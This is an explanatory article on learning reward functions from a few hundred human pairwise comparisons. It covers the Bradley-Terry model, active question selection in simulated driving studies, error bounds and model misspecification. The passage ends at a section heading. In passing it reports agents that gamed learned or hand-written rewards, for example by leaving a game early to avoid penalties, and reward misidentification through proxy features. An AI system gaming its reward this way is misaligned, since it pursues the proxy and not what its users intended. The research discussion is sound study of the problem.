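# How reliably a reward function learned from a few hundred human comparisons expresses what a user intends

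## How comparisons are turned into a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number. Preference-based reward learning derives this rule from human comparisons, so nobody has to write it by hand. A person says which behaviour is better in each of several recorded pairs, a program fits a reward function to the answers, and the agent then trains on the fitted function. Researchers have used the method on simulated cars, robot arms and video games, and it is a common step in training chatbots.

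A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a clip is a short trajectory shown to a person. A comparison, or preference query, is one question put to the person about two clips. The learned reward (for language models, usually "reward model") is the function fitted to the answers. It is an estimate of what the person intends, and its accuracy is the main concern.

Writing the reward by hand fails for many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists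 real cases, including agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

A person could instead demonstrate the task, but few people can steer a robot with dozens of joints and a nonhuman shape. People also don't always want what they would demonstrate. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) cite their earlier finding that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but actually want one that drives more defensively.

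People can judge outputs by scoring them or by comparing them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on these two methods, each with 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, and the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups. When people judged distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted scores 46%, and the median person took 84 seconds to compare and 305 to score. Comparing was faster and more accurate on all seven tasks. But the difference in error was small for rating advertising taglines, the task closest to a matter of taste, at 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores, and "error" there can only mean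 that people disagreed with one another. For preferences, the better-supported reasons to compare are therefore that it is faster and that it avoids a rating scale, which some raters use more generously than others and which each rater uses differently as the session goes on.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from answers to numbers, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the person's choices follow some reward function R, but noisily. The chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

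$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

where R(A) is the reward summed over all the steps of A. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%; if A is ahead by 2, it is 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Fitting runs the formula backwards. The program looks for the reward function under which the answers actually given were as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

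$$\text{loss}(R) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the current estimate gives A a reward 2 higher than B's, which implies a probability of about 0.88 that the person chooses A. If the person chose A, the comparison adds −log 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss. If the person chose B, it adds 2.13. Each disagreement pulls the estimate towards the person's answer, and pulls harder when the wrong prediction was more confident.

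The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned reward to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. A difference of 1 means only that the person is predicted to pick the better option 73% of the time, so a more consistent person yields larger fitted differences for the same tastes. Many researchers represent this consistency with a multiplier on the reward, called the rationality coefficient, which is high for someone who rarely errs and zero for someone who answers at random.

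The formula also gives mistaken answers too much weight when the two rewards are far apart. If A is ahead by 10, the formula gives B almost no chance of being chosen, so one accidental choice of B adds 10 to the loss. People sometimes make such mistakes even when the pair is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which keeps every prediction at or below 95% and limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.

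### Weighted features and neural networks

The Bradley-Terry model works with any kind of function R. In robotics the classic choice is a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, or measured properties of a behaviour, that the designer chooses. Basu and colleagues use seven features for driving, including speed, distance to other cars, and closeness to the centre of the lane, so they only have to learn seven weights from the comparisons.

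Suppose a reward function gives speed a weight of 0.5 and distance to other cars a weight of 2. Clip A is faster than clip B by 2 units but closer to the other cars by 1. The difference in reward is 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 = −1, so the model gives A a 27% chance of being preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fitting such a reward is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two clips' features. A feature with the same value in both clips therefore drops out, because its weight is multiplied by zero. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where a robot works out which features a person's earlier teaching left unclear and then favours pairs of trajectories that differ in those features.

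If the user cares about something the designer left off the list of features, no weights in a linear reward can express it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) calls the linear form a strong assumption and replaces it with a more flexible statistical model. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) keep the hand-written driving features and add one that a neural network learns from the comparisons. The enlarged reward predicts users' answers better.

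A neural reward doesn't require anyone to list the right features in advance. Christiano and colleagues train networks that take in what the agent observes and does at each step and output a number. Because nobody has ruled out the wrong features, anything in the input that helps predict the answers can end up in the reward. Reward models for language are somewhere between the two kinds. Liu and colleagues describe the usual design as a weighted sum over the internal representation of a pretrained language model, which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Training normally adjusts the representation along with the weights.

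### How much one answer can settle

An answer to "A or B?" has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, illustrates the limit with a car at an intersection. A person watches one clip in which the car speeds up and another in which it slows down, and the learner gets only one bit from the person's choice. At best, each answer halves the set of reward functions that are still possible. If a reward function has seven weights and each can take ten values, there are ten million combinations, and identifying the right one takes at least 24 answers.

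In practice it takes more comparisons, because answers are noisy. If two reward functions are equally plausible, and one puts A ahead by 1 while the other puts B ahead by 1, the person picks the option their own reward function favours only 73% of the time. The answer then gives about 0.16 bits of information. If the gap is 2, it gives about 0.47 bits. If both functions favour A by the same margin, the answer gives no information about which is right. In active querying, the learner therefore chooses each next comparison by how much information its answer is expected to give, instead of drawing pairs at random.

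By this count of bits, a few hundred comparisons are still plenty to fit a handful of weights, but very few for a network with thousands of parameters. A more serious problem is that there are questions no number of comparisons can settle.

### Two features that move together

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. Suppose the reward has two features, size and redness, with weights w₁ and w₂, and the preferred clip scores 1 unit higher on both. The difference in reward is then w₁ + w₂, so the comparisons can determine only the sum of the weights. A reward that counts only size (w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0), one that counts only colour (w₁ = 0, w₂ =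 2) and an even mixture (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1) all predict that the person will choose the large red box 88% of the time. A thousand more comparisons of the same sort would not help distinguish between the three.

When a large blue box is compared with a small red one, the difference in reward becomes w₁ − w₂, and the three rewards give the large box an 88%, 12% and 50% chance of being preferred, respectively. Colour is a proxy here because it matches what the user wants in every comparison seen but differs from it elsewhere.

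A neural reward function can learn to follow colour instead of size if the two always match in the training data. Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with two cubes, the larger always red, and 1,000 synthetic labels, which a program generated from a known rule in place of a person. The learned reward predicted 98% of new answers correctly while the colours stayed the same, and 54% after the researchers swapped them. A version that used camera images fell from 83% to 17%, far below chance, so it was mostly following colour. On a task where the arm pushed the cube, however, accuracy fell only from 100% to 99%. The comparisons fit both size and colour, so which one the reward follows depends on something else, such as the details of the task or the network, and the user can't control it.

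More data helped only a little. Hwang and colleagues also trained one plain Bradley-Terry model on two tasks at once, with the larger cube red in one and blue in the other, which gives the model some evidence that colour doesn't matter. Raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 increased its accuracy on the swapped picking task from 57% to 69%. When each answer came with a reason ("the cube is larger") and the training method used it, the same increase in comparisons raised accuracy from 73% to 91%. The labels were synthetic and the reasons always correct, so results with real users would probably be worse. Still, the gap suggests that the plain comparisons were limited mainly by a lack of variety or explanation, and only secondarily by their number.

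### Four tests of success

Researchers have four main ways to check whether a learned reward has captured what the user wants or a proxy for it, and some of these would reveal much more than others.

The weakest check is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training whose answer the learned reward predicts correctly. It is easy to compute, and it catches a reward that has only memorised its training data. But the held-out comparisons normally come from the same pool of clips, where the same features are correlated, and the colour-following reward above scored 98% on them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has high held-out accuracy but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. An agent searches for the behaviour that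 scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the comparisons. This difference between the behaviours on which a reward was learned and those on which it is used is called distribution shift.

Christiano and colleagues trained the agent and the reward function together. While the agent practised, a person compared new clips of its behaviour, and the program kept refitting the reward function to those comparisons. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. This is evidence that comparisons can steer an agent, but it is weaker evidence about the reward function, because the agent learned from a succession of estimates, each corrected around what the agent was doing at the time.

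Relearning tests a learned reward by freezing its final version and training a new agent on it from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that, on a simulated running robot, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of comparisons made that agent better but new agents worse. The paper suggests this happens because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons give little information about the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with. New agents did well in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses preferences to correct a faulty existing reward. They came close to the best possible behaviour in three simulated environments, though in one of them performance declined when training ran much longer.

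The most demanding check is transfer, which means using the learned reward in an environment or situation other than the one in which the person made the comparisons. Features that always varied together in the original setting can vary separately in the new one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example from small grid worlds, though its rewards were fitted to true reward values rather than to comparisons. One learned reward had clearly wrong values, yet agents trained on it in the original environment did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a changed environment, the same reward would have failed completely. The example also shows that passing a more demanding one of the four checks does not guarantee passing the easier ones, since a reward with wrong values can still, by luck, produce the right behaviour.

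Not every user needs the most demanding check. McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who wants one agent for one fixed job can keep the agent and discard the reward, though in their view that person has learned a behaviour rather than a reward function. Researchers count both the weights of a simulated car's driving style and a simulated robot's backflip from 900 comparisons as successes, but they judged the two by different standards. Assessing how reliably a few hundred comparisons express what a user intends therefore means asking which of these checks the learned reward passes (new answers, the agent trained with it, a fresh agent, a new environment), how many comparisons that takes, and whether choosing the questions well changes the result.

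## Driving style from comparisons chosen by the learner

A simulated car is a natural first case because a few weights can describe much of a driving style and anyone who drives can judge one. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that generates two short clips of a car, asks a person which is better, and uses the answer to generate the next pair. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the study in more detail.

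### The car and the belief over its weights

In each question, an orange car shares a road with a white one. The program first fixes the scenario, meaning where both cars start and everything the white car will do. It then shows the person two clips of how the orange car could drive over the next five time steps. Both clips use the same scenario, so the person judges only the orange car's driving.

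Five features, computed from each clip by hand-written formulas, measure how close the car comes to the edge of the road, how well it stays in its lane, how far its speed is from the limit, whether it points along the road, and how close it gets to the other car. The reward is linear, R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the five features, each summed over the steps of trajectory ξ, and w lists their weights.

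The program doesn't settle on one estimate of w. It keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. At the start, all weight vectors of length up to 1 are equally likely. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each vector by the chance that someone with those weights would have answered that way:

$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto p(w)\, f_\varphi(w), \qquad f_\varphi(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\cdot\varphi}}$$

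Here φ is the chosen clip's features minus the rejected clip's, and f is the Bradley-Terry formula. Weights that clearly contradict the answer lose most of their probability, but that probability never reaches zero, so later answers can correct a mistaken one.

### Choosing the question that removes the most volume

The starting belief is like a solid ball of candidate weights. A question about clips A and B cuts the ball with a flat plane through its centre: weights on one side favour A, and weights on the other favour B. The answer shrinks the probability on the side it contradicts. The probability that disappears, before the program rescales the rest, is called the volume removed. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most volume even if the less helpful answer comes back:

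$$\max_{\varphi}\ \min\big\{\, E[1 - f_{\varphi}(w)],\ \ E[1 - f_{-\varphi}(w)] \,\big\}$$

In this formula, φ is Φ(A) − Φ(B), and E is the average over the current belief. The search covers only values of φ that two drivable trajectories in the same scenario can produce. The first average is the predicted chance that the person picks B, and the second is the predicted chance that the person picks A. The formula therefore favours the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, ideally one where the person is equally likely to pick A or B.

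To compute the averages, the program samples weight vectors from the belief. It then adjusts the cars' starting positions and controls step by step to raise the score. This lets it construct situations that ordinary driving data would rarely contain, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

The program plans only one question ahead, and Sadigh proves a limit on how far this can leave it behind the best possible strategy. With ln(1/ε) times as many questions, the method removes at least 1 − ε times the volume that the best strategy would have removed. For ε = 0.05, it removes at least 95% of that volume with three times as many questions. The proof assumes that people err exactly as the formula predicts. It also ignores errors from sampling and from a search that can get stuck on a mediocre pair. The guarantee is only relative to the best possible strategy, which also fails to distinguish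 two sets of weights if no drivable clips would separate them.

### Two features and ten answers

An example with only two reward features shows how much good questions could reduce the number of comparisons needed. If the person never errs, only the direction of the weights matters, since doubling both of them changes no preference. This direction is an angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Each question corresponds to a line through the origin, and the answer shows which side of it the true direction is on. The first answer leaves a range of 180 degrees. If each later line cuts the remaining range in half, ten answers leave 360/2¹⁰, or about 0.35 degrees.

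A line drawn at random usually misses the remaining range, and then the learner gains nothing from the answer. After n random questions with perfect answers, the range around the true direction averages 360/(n + 1) degrees, or 33 degrees for ten questions. Matching ten perfectly chosen questions takes about 1,000 random ones.

Noise removes most of this advantage. A line that halves a narrow range passes close to the true direction, so the two clips are worth almost the same to this person. Suppose the largest reward difference between two clips is 5, so that the person picks the better clip of that pair 99% of the time. By the tenth question, the remaining range is 0.7 degrees wide and the reward difference is at most 0.03. The person then picks the better clip at most 51% of the time, and the program would have to repeat the question more than 10,000 times to be 95% sure which half contains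 the true direction.

When answers are noisy, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. In this example, the best possible questions leave a typical error of about 7 degrees after ten answers, 2.3 degrees after 100 and 0.7 degrees after 1,000. A randomly drawn pair with equally large feature differences gives on average about a quarter as much information as the best pair, so choosing the best pairs reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about four, compared with 100 when the answers were perfect. A few hundred noisy answers can still place two weights to within a degree or two, but most of that precision comes from the number of answers.

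### Synthetic answers and real drivers

Sadigh and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic labels from an ideal user with known weights. They measured the cosine of the angle between the candidate weights and the true ones, averaged over the learner's belief. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 for a perfect match. After 200 questions, the belief was concentrated near the true weights.

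The method learned faster than two simpler ones. One picked a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the belief, and showed the best driving according to each. The other searched a ready-made list for the question that would remove the most volume. The method lost its lead over the ready-made list when the researchers let the methods ask about any feature differences, without having to find trajectories that produce them. Constructing clips from scratch therefore seems to help because a list of drivable clips covers the useful questions poorly.

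The test with people was much smaller. Each participant gave ten answers, which adjusted a reference belief. Since nobody knows a real person's true weights, participants used a seven-point scale to rate driving produced by the learned weights and by slightly and heavily altered versions of them. They preferred the driving from the learned weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh concludes that the study does not yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car. The thesis attributes this to the features and the simulator.

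The study's design may also have contributed. Each person gave only ten answers, and learning began from the same belief for everyone, so the results had little chance to differ between people. If the reference belief already produced sensible driving, it might have beaten the altered versions without any answers. A later study collected far more answers per person, which helps to separate these explanations.

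### Questions in batches

The person has to wait while the program optimises each question and updates the belief. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) reduces the waiting by choosing several questions at once, but the program then has to choose the tenth question in a batch without knowing the first nine answers. It also has to look for pairs that are both informative and different, because the ten highest-scoring pairs may be near copies of one another.

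The journal version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), reports that choosing questions one at a time was slow and that random questions did poorly because many were redundant. Batches chosen with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of dissimilar items, clearly outperformed both.

Ten people aged 18 to 53 answered 150 questions, in batches of ten, on each of two simulated tasks, driving (with four features) and tossing an object towards targets. When the speed was fixed and the system chose only the steering, 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. Tossing took about 100 answers. The researchers judged both tasks by looking at the behaviour, so these figures are estimates of when it looked right and don't show that the weights were accurate.

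Even after 150 answers, the drivers' weights were very close to one another. A shortage of answers therefore can't fully explain why the 2017 participants looked alike. In the tossing task, people's weights varied with the target they preferred, so the same method can distinguish between people when a task offers clearly different goals.

### Questions that people can answer

With the Bradley-Terry formula, volume removal can give its highest score to a comparison that provides no information. Suppose two weight vectors are equally plausible, and one favours clip A by 2 while the other favours clip B by 2. The answer is unpredictable, so the pair gets the highest possible score of 0.5. The score stays at 0.5 if the gaps shrink to 0.2, or even if the clips are identical, but the information in the answer falls from 0.47 bits to 0.007 bits and then to zero. In practice, Sadigh replaces the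 Bradley-Terry formula with a simpler function that is faster to sample from. Identical clips would remove no volume under that function, so the severity of the weakness depends on which function a program uses.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) addresses the balance between how much a question could teach and how easily a person can answer it. The criterion that achieves this is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. In Zhao (2024), in *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, a set of lecture slides, the formula is

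$$\max_{Q}\ H(w) - E_{c}\big[H(w \mid c, Q)\big]$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and c is the person's answer to question Q. An equivalent way to write it is

$$\max_{Q}\ H(c \mid Q) - E_{w}\big[H(c \mid w, Q)\big]$$

The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is high when even someone who knew the person's weights couldn't predict it, because the clips are too close to call. Subtracting the second term from the first favours questions that the person can answer easily but the program can't yet predict, and gives a pair of identical clips a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

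Katz and colleagues report that information gain has performed better than volume removal, but they also show an odd question it produced. One clip showed a car repeatedly crashing into another, and the other clip showed a car leaving the road and driving backwards. The answer may reveal how much someone minds collisions compared with leaving the road, but neither clip resembles driving that anyone would want. Katz and colleagues therefore drew likely but clearly different weight vectors from the belief and showed the best driving according to each. This is close to the simpler method that learned more slowly in the 2017 simulations, so they gave up some theoretical efficiency to get clips that make sense. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) also object, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, that reducing uncertainty about weights can itself be the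 wrong aim, because different weights may produce the same behaviour.

Some evidence from people suggests that choosing questions well helps. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), 22 people answered questions while a simulated car was driving, such as whether it should slow down or overtake on the right. The paper's method needed fewer questions on average than asking at random or asking whenever the program was uncertain, and it scored better on average than either. It beat random questions on every individual measure, but it beat uncertainty-based questions significantly on only one. That fits the two-feature calculation, in which noise shrinks the gap between good and perfect questions.

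### Demonstrations as a starting point

A program can also ask fewer questions by starting from a better belief. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient. In their method, a person first demonstrates the task, the program turns the demonstration into a starting belief, and comparisons then refine that belief. In the two-feature example, a demonstration that narrowed the direction to a 45-degree range would replace three perfect answers, or many more noisy ones.

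*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) starts with observations of how other people drive, then uses a passenger's comparisons to tune the settings of a car's trajectory planner. Its evidence so far comes from simulation.

For driving, though, a person's own demonstration may not show how they want a car to drive. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) describes the experiment which found that people want a car to drive more defensively than they do. Participants drove a simulated 9.6-mile course with several tasks. In a second session they compared their own driving style with a more aggressive one and a more defensive one, without knowing that one of the three was theirs. They tended to believe that the style they preferred was their own, but the style they took to be theirs had little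 correlation with how they had driven.

A driver can demonstrate in good faith and still teach the car the wrong style. An initial estimate of the reward function based on that demonstration would favor driving that is too aggressive, and some of the comparisons would go towards correcting it. The more weight the estimate gives the demonstration, the more comparisons this takes. Comparisons don't have this problem, because they can show people driving styles that they would never produce themselves.

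### Asking which feature mattered

Basu and colleagues get more out of each pair of clips by adding a feature query. After choosing a clip, the person also says which of the seven driving features was most responsible for the choice. The model assumes that people usually name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward:

$$P(\text{feature } i) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_i |\Delta_i|}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, w_j |\Delta_j|}}$$

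where Δᵢ is the difference in feature i between the clips and β is the rationality coefficient for such questions. Suppose speed contributes 1 to the difference in reward, distance to other cars contributes 2, the other five features are the same in both clips, and β is 1. The person then names distance about 49% of the time, speed 18%, and each of the other five about 7%. An answer with seven options can carry up to 2.8 bits, compared with one for a plain comparison.

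Basu and colleagues ran simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions. Feature queries improved all four accuracy measures, whether the synthetic answers were perfect or noisy. With perfect answers, the effect was weakest on the angle between the best estimate and the true weights, and far stronger on the probability that the belief gave to the true weights. Letting simulated users skip feature queries when they were unsure helped further. For one set of true weights, the share of the belief close to the truth rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the program also took skipping into account in choosing its questions, the share fell to 0.23, so a more realistic model of the person doesn't necessarily give a better reward. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal works badly with this model of skipping.

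Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then tried both methods. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query, and the researchers learned one reward from each set. In ten test situations, participants compared the best driving according to each reward, and preferred the driving based on feature queries 74% of the time. Both methods used the same number of clip pairs, but the feature queries doubled the number of questions, so the study does not show whether 40 plain comparisons would have done as well. The 74% also measures only which driving participants preferred, and even the driving they chose may have differed from what they wanted.

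In a small pilot study, the estimated rationality coefficient for the comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared clips and 5.65 when they also answered feature queries. For a reward difference of 1, people would choose the better clip 83% of the time in the first case and more than 99% of the time in the second. Basu and colleagues give two possible reasons. Their program chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge, and people felt that thinking about the features helped them compare. In either case, a program can reduce the noise in people's answers by asking better questions, so the noise isn't a fixed property of the person.

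### Telling one driver from another

The similar weights in the 2017 and 2018 studies leave it unclear whether these methods learn what a particular user wants from a car or what almost everyone wants, because either would produce sensible driving and good ratings. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes another study of ten drivers, part of work on preferences that change with traffic. The drivers varied widely in how much they cared about the lane centre and the road edge, but were very similar on speed and avoiding collisions. Drivers seem to have individual tastes, but there may be little to personalise in the features that matter most for safety.

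Katz and colleagues tested this more directly. They note that the rewards learned in the 2017 study were similar across participants, and suggest that telling users apart may require more expressive features. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen questions and then a standard set of 75 test questions. With four hand-written features, the best trajectories under the learned rewards were almost identical for 14 of the drivers. The fifteenth had often chosen clips of a car going backwards, and the best trajectory under that driver's learned reward began with the car reversing.

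The researchers then trained a small neural network for each driver to provide one extra feature, using 70 of the 100 answers for training and 30 to select the best networks. The extra feature raised accuracy on the test questions by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. Gains were small for people whose answers the hand-written features already predicted well. The drivers' best trajectories now differed visibly, and they were safe for everyone except the one person whose accuracy had not improved. The added flexibility did harm in this case, and this person's answers were the ones the hand-written features alone had predicted most accurately.

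The improvement in accuracy is good evidence that the four features left out something people cared about, but weaker evidence that the learned rewards differ because the drivers do. Each network has about 600 adjustable numbers and learned from 70 answers, so two networks could differ a good deal even if they had learned from the same person. A stricter test would check whether a driver's own reward predicts that driver's answers better than another driver's reward does. This could be done with the standard test questions, but Katz and colleagues compare only the two kinds of reward for each driver.

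A learned feature is also limited by its inputs. One driver's network favoured a position to the left of the other car, but it could not distinguish being ahead from being behind because its input included only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input showing whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, the network showed that this driver preferred to be in front. The program had chosen all 100 questions using the hand-written features, so none was chosen to reveal what those features missed.

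Small errors in an individual's learned reward can matter when another system relies on it. Sadigh studied an autonomous car that uses a learned reward to predict what a nearby human driver will do, and calculated how wrong the reward could be before the car might crash. The car stayed safe when changing lanes as long as the error was below 0.11, but at an intersection it might crash with an error of only 0.025. Sadigh used 100 comparisons to estimate a bound of 0.1 on the actual error, which was just small enough for the lane change but four times too large for the intersection.

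## How many comparisons a linear reward needs in theory

Whether 100 comparisons give accurate enough weights for a lane change or an intersection depends on how fast the error shrinks with more answers. Theory gives this rate for the simplest case, a linear reward with d known features and a person whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

### The error bound

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the usual Bradley-Terry fit. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

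$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}+\lambda B^2}$$

Here θ* is the vector of true weights, θ̂ the vector of fitted weights, n the number of comparisons, and C a constant. L is the maximum length of an option's feature vector, and B is the maximum length of the weight vector. The number γ = 1/(2 + e^{LB} + e^{−LB}) gets smaller as the possible rewards get larger. The matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, where x is one option's feature vector minus the other's. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that accounts for any directions the comparisons don't cover. If they cover every direction, λ can be zero, and the error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).

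The left-hand side is not the ordinary distance between two sets of weights. With λ at zero, its square is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot x_i\big)^2$$

which is the average squared error in the predicted reward difference, taken over the pairs the person compared. If a feature drops out of every pair because both options have the same value for it, a mistake in its weight adds nothing to the sum. The bound leaves such mistakes out because no answer could reveal them. A positive λ brings the missing direction into the formula, but there the bound is no tighter than the limit B that the proof assumed at the start.

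The theorem doesn't specify C. But when the two options in each pair are close in reward, the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a typical error of about 2√(d/n). For seven driving features, that is 0.53 after 100 comparisons, 0.26 after 400 and 0.13 after 1,600, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. An error of 0.53 turns a prediction that should be 50% into 63%. A few hundred comparisons are therefore enough for useful estimates of seven weights, provided the pairs vary in all seven features. Reaching an error of 0.53 with 4,096 weights, the size of a small language model's internal representation, would take about 58,500 comparisons.

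The bound grows quickly because of γ when some questions could have obvious answers. If LB rises from 1 to 5, γ falls from 0.20 to 0.0067, and the number of comparisons that guarantees a given error rises by a factor of about 870. The proof assumes the worst case for every question, so the number actually needed is usually much lower.

### Directions that the comparisons barely cover

Suppose the clips in a pair typically differ by 1 unit in speed but by only 0.1 in distance to the road edge, and the two differences are unrelated. The edge difference then has a hundredth of the variance of the speed difference. After 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.1 for the speed weight and 1 for the edge weight. Reducing the edge weight's standard error to 0.1 takes 40,000 comparisons.

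On clips like those the person compared, the poorly estimated edge weight hardly matters. An error of 1 in the weight changes the reward difference by only 0.1, so held-out accuracy would look fine. But on a road where clips differ by a full unit in edge distance, the same error changes a predicted preference from 50% to 73%.

A direction can also be poorly covered when it combines features that each vary a lot. Suppose the robot should pick up the large box, and that box is red in 99 of every 100 comparisons and blue in the other one. The comparisons then cover the sum of the size and colour weights 99 times as well as their difference. Only four of 400 answers help show whether the person cares about size or colour.

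Choosing which pairs to ask about can help a lot here. Zhu and colleagues note that an active learner could ask about the pair whose feature difference x is least covered by past comparisons, meaning the pair with the largest xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x. Unlike volume removal, this rule ignores how the person is likely to answer. If the rule chose pairs so that the large box was blue in half the comparisons, separating size from colour would take about 50 times fewer answers. In the earlier two-feature driving example, good questions reduced the number of answers needed only by a factor of about four, because random pairs already covered every direction. How much active querying helps therefore depends largely on how unevenly ordinary comparisons cover the possible feature differences.

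Small errors on the compared pairs don't guarantee good behaviour either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the option with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Their remedy, pessimism, subtracts a penalty from each option's estimated reward, with a larger penalty for options whose features the comparisons cover poorly. In the same problem, the pessimistic choice's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Pessimism works only if the comparisons cover the best option reasonably well, which is hard to check without knowing which option is best.

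### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

People's answers may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when they don't, the fitted reward converges to the one whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. "Closest" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the pairs in the data, so frequent pairs count for more.

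The mix of questions can change the learned reward when no reward function fits the person's preferences. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No reward function can express this cycle. If the program asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If it asks about A and B eight times as often as about each other pair, the best fit predicts 66% for A over B, close to the truth, but only 42% for B over C and for C over A. An active learner chooses the mix of questions, so when the model is wrong, its choices affect what it learns as well as how fast.

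The formula holds exactly if the data could have come from drawing the preferred option from a pool of better options and, independently, the rejected option from a pool of worse ones. An option's reward is then the logarithm of how many times more common it is in the better pool than in the worse one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that this model may be wrong if, for example, someone writes the preferred text by editing the rejected one.

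In a simulation, researchers fitted the model to two sets of synthetic answers, one that followed the model's formula and one that broke it but had the same best-fitting reward. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. Between 128 and 512 comparisons, the error hardly changed in either set.

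People may also be unable to choose between two drives, for example when they care about both speed and safety and neither drive is better overall. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the person answer "incomparable" and learn a separate reward for each objective. Fitting such a model is harder, and their error bound includes a term that more comparisons don't remove.

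### Margin and connectivity

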